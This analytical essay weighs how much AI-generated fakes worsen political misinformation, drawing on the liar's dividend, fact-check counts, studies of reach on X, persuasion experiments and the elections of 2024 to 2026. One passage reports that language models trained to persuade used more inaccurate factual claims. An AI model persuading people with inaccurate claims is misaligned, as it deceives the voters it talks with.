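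Others had doubted the photo before Trump did. He shared another person's post that made a similar accusation, and social media users had pointed to distorted hands as evidence of AI. Farid traced the distortion to a low-resolution copy of the photo. Some of these users were probably sincere, but politicians can still use the public's mistaken doubts about a real picture. Such doubts can also hurt a politician. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, a video showed the president in good health, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup.

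In September 2025 reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. He said it was probably AI because the windows were sealed, then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (Newsday, 2025). Hours earlier a White House official had said the person was "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance", according to Bennett's *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (2025). Farid found that the shadows and the movement of the flags were consistent with a real video.

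The remark describes the liar's dividend almost exactly, which is probably why people remember it, but it is weak evidence that the tactic works. Trump may have been joking, and he may have believed that the windows didn't open, in which case his denial was a mistake rather than a lie. He also had little to gain, since the video showed nothing worse than a bag falling. The episode does show that a president could contradict his own press office about a video and offer AI as the explanation.

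Emmanuel Macron's complaint in October 2026 was much vaguer. After protests over living costs in France turned into riots and looting, Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. Macron replied that there had been "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

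Such images did exist. Two days before Macron spoke, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) identified one through SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple 'stripped and robbed' during riots is AI* (2026) covered another. But Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found that some of the false footage was old and showed unrelated events, so AI was only part of the problem.

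Macron's statement was therefore true of at least some images, but too vague for anyone to check as a whole. There is no sign that he meant to deny the looting, but someone who dislikes a genuine video of it can assume it was one of the fakes he had in mind. He could have avoided this by naming the images, and fact-checkers had already identified at least one.

Macron had benefited from this kind of doubt before. During the 2017 French election, Russian hackers stole documents from his campaign, altered some and published them. His staff had planted false documents in their own system so that people would distrust whatever leaked. Chesney and Citron praise this as a smart defense, and it helped discredit forgeries. It must also have made any genuine document in the leak easier to dismiss.

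A politician targeted by a deepfake has to say the video is fake, just as a politician lying about a real video does. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 participants false stories that implicated a politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos, whether deepfakes or cheapfakes, substantially damaged the politician's reputation, while text alone did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. If voters learned to ignore every politician who called a video a deepfake, liars would no longer benefit from the claim, but victims of deepfakes would lose a defence. A fact-check can help victims without helping liars, provided that voters trust the fact-checker.

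### Does AI add anything to an ordinary denial?

Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real but think AI adds little or nothing to it. Politicians have always tried to discredit accurate stories with whatever excuse was available. They argue that an excuse works mainly because listeners already trust the person making it, and that journalists can still check a recording against other footage and witnesses' accounts. They also point out that no systematic research has shown the "it's just AI" defence changing a major political story.

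Earlier cases support them. In 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, Fouts called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. That year Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed photographs of police violence in Catalonia as fake. Trump also misled people about crowds without using AI. Three days before his post about Harris, he had falsely compared his own audience of January 6, 2021, with the roughly 250,000 people who came to hear Martin Luther King in 1963.

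There is also some evidence that loyalty matters more than technology when people judge a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed replies to a deepfake about Sudan's war. Of the comments, 37 percent expressed distrust of the source, 15 percent supported the person in the recording, and only 10 percent raised the possibility of AI. Most people who rejected the fake seem to have done so because it clashed with their politics, and people could reject a real recording for the same reason.

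The experiments support Simon and Altay less than they first appear to. Claiming misinformation didn't clearly work better than a plain denial, but that comparison used only written scandals, and the politician called the story false and misleading without mentioning AI. Schiff and colleagues also point out that plain denials may work better now that people expect fake news. If so, AI could be making both kinds of denial more effective, and a comparison between them wouldn't show it. The gains among opposing voters also fit poorly with Simon and Altay's argument, since those voters had little reason to trust the politician.

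For written reports, their objection is probably right. Politicians could always say that a newspaper had made up a quotation, and AI adds little to that excuse. Video is different, because viewers who have just watched a politician say something will find a denial hard to believe unless they know that software could have faked the scene. Any extra advantage from AI should therefore appear mostly with video. Schiff and colleagues found little effect there by 2022, but Grohmann and colleagues have since found one. To measure it, researchers could show two groups the same genuine video, after first showing one group a convincing deepfake of someone else. Within each group, they could then compare the effect of a plain denial with that of a claim that the video was made with AI.

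## How much has AI worsened political misinformation?

AI has made political fakes cheaper and more common, but it is much less clear that voters are more misinformed as a result. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) first set out the sceptical argument, and Simon and Altay developed it two years later. They point out that three things have to happen before AI-made misinformation can affect an election: AI has to add more false material than reliable material, people have to notice the false material among everything else competing for their attention, and it has to change what they think or do. They grant the first for the sake of argument and see the second as the main obstacle.

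### Supply and demand

Their central claim, already in the 2023 paper, is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would raise consumption only if false stories were scarce, or if people were looking for them and couldn't find them. Neither seems likely. False stories are free and plentiful, most go unnoticed, and a small group of very active users does most of the reading and sharing. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, so people's reasons for believing them seem to matter more than access.

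A recent British fake fits this account. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated clip of a woman arguing that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. The European Digital Media Observatory, which runs a network of fact-checkers, reports in *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026) that claims of Muslims threatening Christian traditions circulate every Christmas. In December 2025 people spread these claims with misleading videos of Christmas markets as well as AI-made content. People who wanted to share such claims already had plenty of material before AI.

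The argument is weaker for people who aren't looking for anything, because social media feeds show them posts they never searched for. A false report that a candidate has dropped out can mislead them even if they had no wish to hear it. Supply can also increase reach if, as former Facebook data engineer Frances Haugen thinks, people can get past a platform's moderation by making many slightly different versions of a post (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that a fake may have more effect when little other information is available on its subject.

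The 2023 paper also compares AI's effects on false and reliable news. It estimates that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for the overall effect to favor misinformation. For example, if someone reads 98 reliable news items and 2 false ones, a 1 percent increase in reliable news is about one extra item, and false news would have to grow by 49 percent to match it. But this ratio is a poor guide to harm, because an extra true article about the economy doesn't cancel out a false one about where to vote.

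### What fact-checkers count

In December 2025, the 38 organisations in EDMO's count published 1,605 fact-checks, and 252 of them (16 percent) dealt with content made or altered with AI. This was a record, after several months of steady increases. The share has roughly levelled off since then. It was 15 percent in June 2026, dropped in August and returned to 15 percent in September, when 235 of 1,525 fact-checks from 35 organisations dealt with such content, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

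The August drop may not mean fewer AI fakes, because a surge of claims that don't use AI lowers AI's share even if the number of AI fakes stays the same. In August, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, set off a wave of false claims, and immigration made up about 22 percent of fact-checks, compared with 14 percent in September.

In Britain the rise has been steeper. The charity Full Fact published 4 AI-related fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026 AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

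These figures describe what fact-checkers wrote about, which can differ greatly from what people saw. For example, if 16 of every 100 false claims they checked involved AI, and each AI fake reached 10,000 people while each of the other claims reached 200,000, AI would account for about 1 percent of the views. If the audience sizes were swapped, it would account for almost 80 percent.

Fact-checkers also choose their cases. They may prefer claims they can settle, and an invisible watermark can quickly show that an image came from AI. Since they can write only so many articles a month, their totals don't show whether misinformation has grown overall. Some AI fakes have probably taken the place of old photographs with false captions, which would raise AI's share without the public seeing more falsehoods.

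### How far AI fakes spread

The best evidence on reach comes from Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025). *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* covers 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X displays only if people with differing views rate it helpful. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts based on their notes, and identified 4,577, about 5 percent, as containing AI-generated content.

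AI posts spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. After adjusting for the type of media, the month and features of the account, such as its number of followers, the researchers found that AI posts received about 11 percent more reposts, 10 percent more impressions (an impression is one appearance of a post on a screen) and 34 percent more likes. The larger difference in likes suggests that people enjoyed the AI posts more. In a smaller sample, 30 percent of the AI posts were about entertainment, compared with 17 percent of the others, while the share about politics was much the same in both groups.

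Together, the posts drew more than 200 billion impressions. Based on the paper's averages, AI posts accounted for about 5.5 percent of these, or 11 billion. That is a lot of exposure, but by this estimate conventional misinformation received about 17 times as much.

The 5 percent figure is uncertain, and the true share could be well above it. To test the language model, three research assistants checked 400 of the posts. They judged that AI content appeared in 75 percent of the posts in the AI group, but also in 22 percent of those in the other group. If both figures were right, roughly a quarter of the whole collection would contain AI content. However, the assistants often disagreed with each other, so many of their judgements were probably mistaken.

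Drolsbach and Pröllochs describe AI posts as slightly less believable and less harmful than other misinformation. A language model made these ratings too, and its believability ratings are mixed. It rated 45 percent of AI posts as highly believable, compared with 42 percent of the others, but it also put a slightly larger share of AI posts in the lowest category. They write in the abstract that AI misinformation tends to come from smaller accounts, but in their results these accounts had more followers on average, about 951,000 compared with 586,000. A few very large accounts could produce that average. The data also leave out every fake that nobody corrected, and they end before the realistic video generators of 2025.

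The harm a fake can do depends on more than how many people see it. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Researchers judged that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, and that the other 66 had little or none. The possible harms included vigilante violence, abuse, financial scams, bad health decisions and changes in political attitudes.

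The researchers didn't design the sample to represent all AI misinformation, so we can't conclude that 41 percent of AI fakes are dangerous. They also judged each item's potential for harm, using a model of how false information leads to harm, and didn't measure what happened to the people who saw it. The list of harms is still a useful correction to a debate that is mostly about votes, because a fake that sets off a riot against a minority does political harm even if nobody changes party.

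### Whether they change minds

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran an early test of whether deepfakes deceive people more than older kinds of fake. They showed Americans invented scandals about a politician as video, audio or text. The deepfakes convinced nearly half of those who saw them, but text and audio were about as convincing. This result predates today's video generators and concerns whether people believe that a scandal happened. In a more recent experiment by Dan, fake videos damaged a politician's reputation and text alone did not. This suggests that a video can hurt someone more than a written story even if it is no more convincing.

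Simon and Altay's case on the third link rests mainly on evidence that political campaigns do little to persuade voters. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman's nine new experiments also averaged zero. In a later experiment by other researchers, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The only effects were small ones on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, knowledge or views of the candidates.

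This is strong evidence about ordinary advertising, where both sides spend heavily and most voters already know whom they prefer. It is less informative about a fake that gives people a false reason to stay at home, which can work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. Calvet-Bademunt recounts that in January 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

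AI might also make persuasion easier by tailoring messages to each voter. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which messages written by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, were persuasive, but no more so when the model tailored them to the reader. Reaching each voter also still costs money. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during this year's midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. That may lower the cost of finding the right voters, but those voters may still ignore the ads.

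The best evidence against the sceptics comes from research on conversations with AI. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

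Simon and Altay had thought that language models might persuade best when the evidence supported their case, because the models in earlier experiments persuaded people by supplying facts and answering particular objections. They left open how closely persuasiveness depended on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that a model can persuade people with a large number of claims even when more of them are wrong.

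This finding doesn't apply directly to fake videos. A chatbot can ask what someone thinks, answer the objection and offer another argument, while a video makes the same claim to everyone. The people in the experiment had also agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, whereas someone scrolling past a video may watch it for two seconds. But a video can seem to show an event directly, which a chatbot's argument can't. The experiment is better evidence of what might happen if voters regularly discussed politics with a chatbot trained to persuade them.

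Few Americans seem to have sought election information from chatbots before this year's midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center they had done so. Many more see AI answers without asking for them. Xinhua reported that about two in five respondents to a survey by a political consultants' foundation had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine.

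Most of those answers were probably right. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and search summaries on questions about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, and found them accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though less often in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is still high when a mistake can keep someone from voting. The chatbots did better on conspiracy theories. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center tested them on false stories about election fraud and found that they consistently disputed them. But most of the chatbots couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

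### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 cases of political AI use from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a message or improve their materials. Where someone did mean to deceive, Kapoor and Narayanan thought a similar fake would usually have been cheap to make without AI. According to Calvet-Bademunt, the Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the British, French and European elections it examined.

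A more dangerous kind of fake appeared in Ireland in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin imitating RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. The video looked like it came from a trusted source, gave her supporters a reason not to vote and left little time for a correction. Connolly won by a large margin, which makes this a weak test of the video's effect. It could have kept some of her supporters at home without changing the result, but the same number might matter in a close race.

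This year's American midterms were a much bigger test. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and that groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90 percent of the ads. In October, Franz and Ridout (2026) found in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many carried no notice that they used AI. The $187 million is still small compared with the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for all spending in the 2024 cycle. An AI-generated ad also isn't necessarily misinformation. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton beneath the words "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater.", and some viewers will have taken it as a cartoon.

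Republicans then suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, the target of the Texas ads, won his Senate race. Javaid (2026) states the conclusion in the title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The election results are evidence against the idea that AI ads could decide elections for whoever bought the most of them. They can't show that the ads had no effect, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. To measure any effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads, preferably after choosing at random who saw them.

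AI-made videos and fake polls targeted candidates on all sides in Spain's general election on November 29. But according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a quarter of the false claims that fact-checkers debunked were about electoral fraud, such as rigged counts and manipulated voter lists, which people can allege without using AI.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped this autumn is harder for the sceptics to explain. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said legitimate outlets were publishing the work. Simon and Altay expect people's reliance on a few trusted sources to protect them from AI-made falsehoods, but here AI helped false stories get into real news outlets,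 where readers had more reason to believe them. The same trick would probably be harder at a national broadcaster, which has more staff than a small outlet to check a stranger's work. There is no evidence of how many people read or believed the stories.

### What each side gets right

The sceptics have the better case on national election results and on the total amount of misinformation. Three years after the sceptics' first paper, fact-checkers were finding far more AI fakes, but nobody had shown that one had changed the winner of a national election. The sceptics' argument about demand also explains why old footage and plain lies remain common even though better fakes are cheap to make. But they relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with strong news media, and in 2023 they warned that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

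Those who worry more are right that the lack of a visible disaster is limited evidence of safety. In *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025), Isabel Linzer and Tim Harper warned against mistaking the success of 2024 for stability. Fakes about the voting process, hoaxes in the last days of a close race and attacks on particular people or minorities could all do serious damage without changing average opinion much. Researchers have measured very little of this. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* criticises the alarm before the 2024 vote for resting on very little evidence, and the same standard should apply to confident reassurance.

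Fear of misinformation may also affect voters who never believe a fake. In a YouGov poll commissioned by Full Fact (2026), 80 percent of British adults said they were concerned about political misinformation, and 27 percent of those, or more than a fifth of all adults, said it had affected how likely they were to vote. People don't always explain their own behaviour reliably, and the question covered all misinformation, not just AI-generated content. But if even some of them are right, warnings about AI could also keep people from voting. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already cautioned that exaggerated warnings might make people trust accurate news less.
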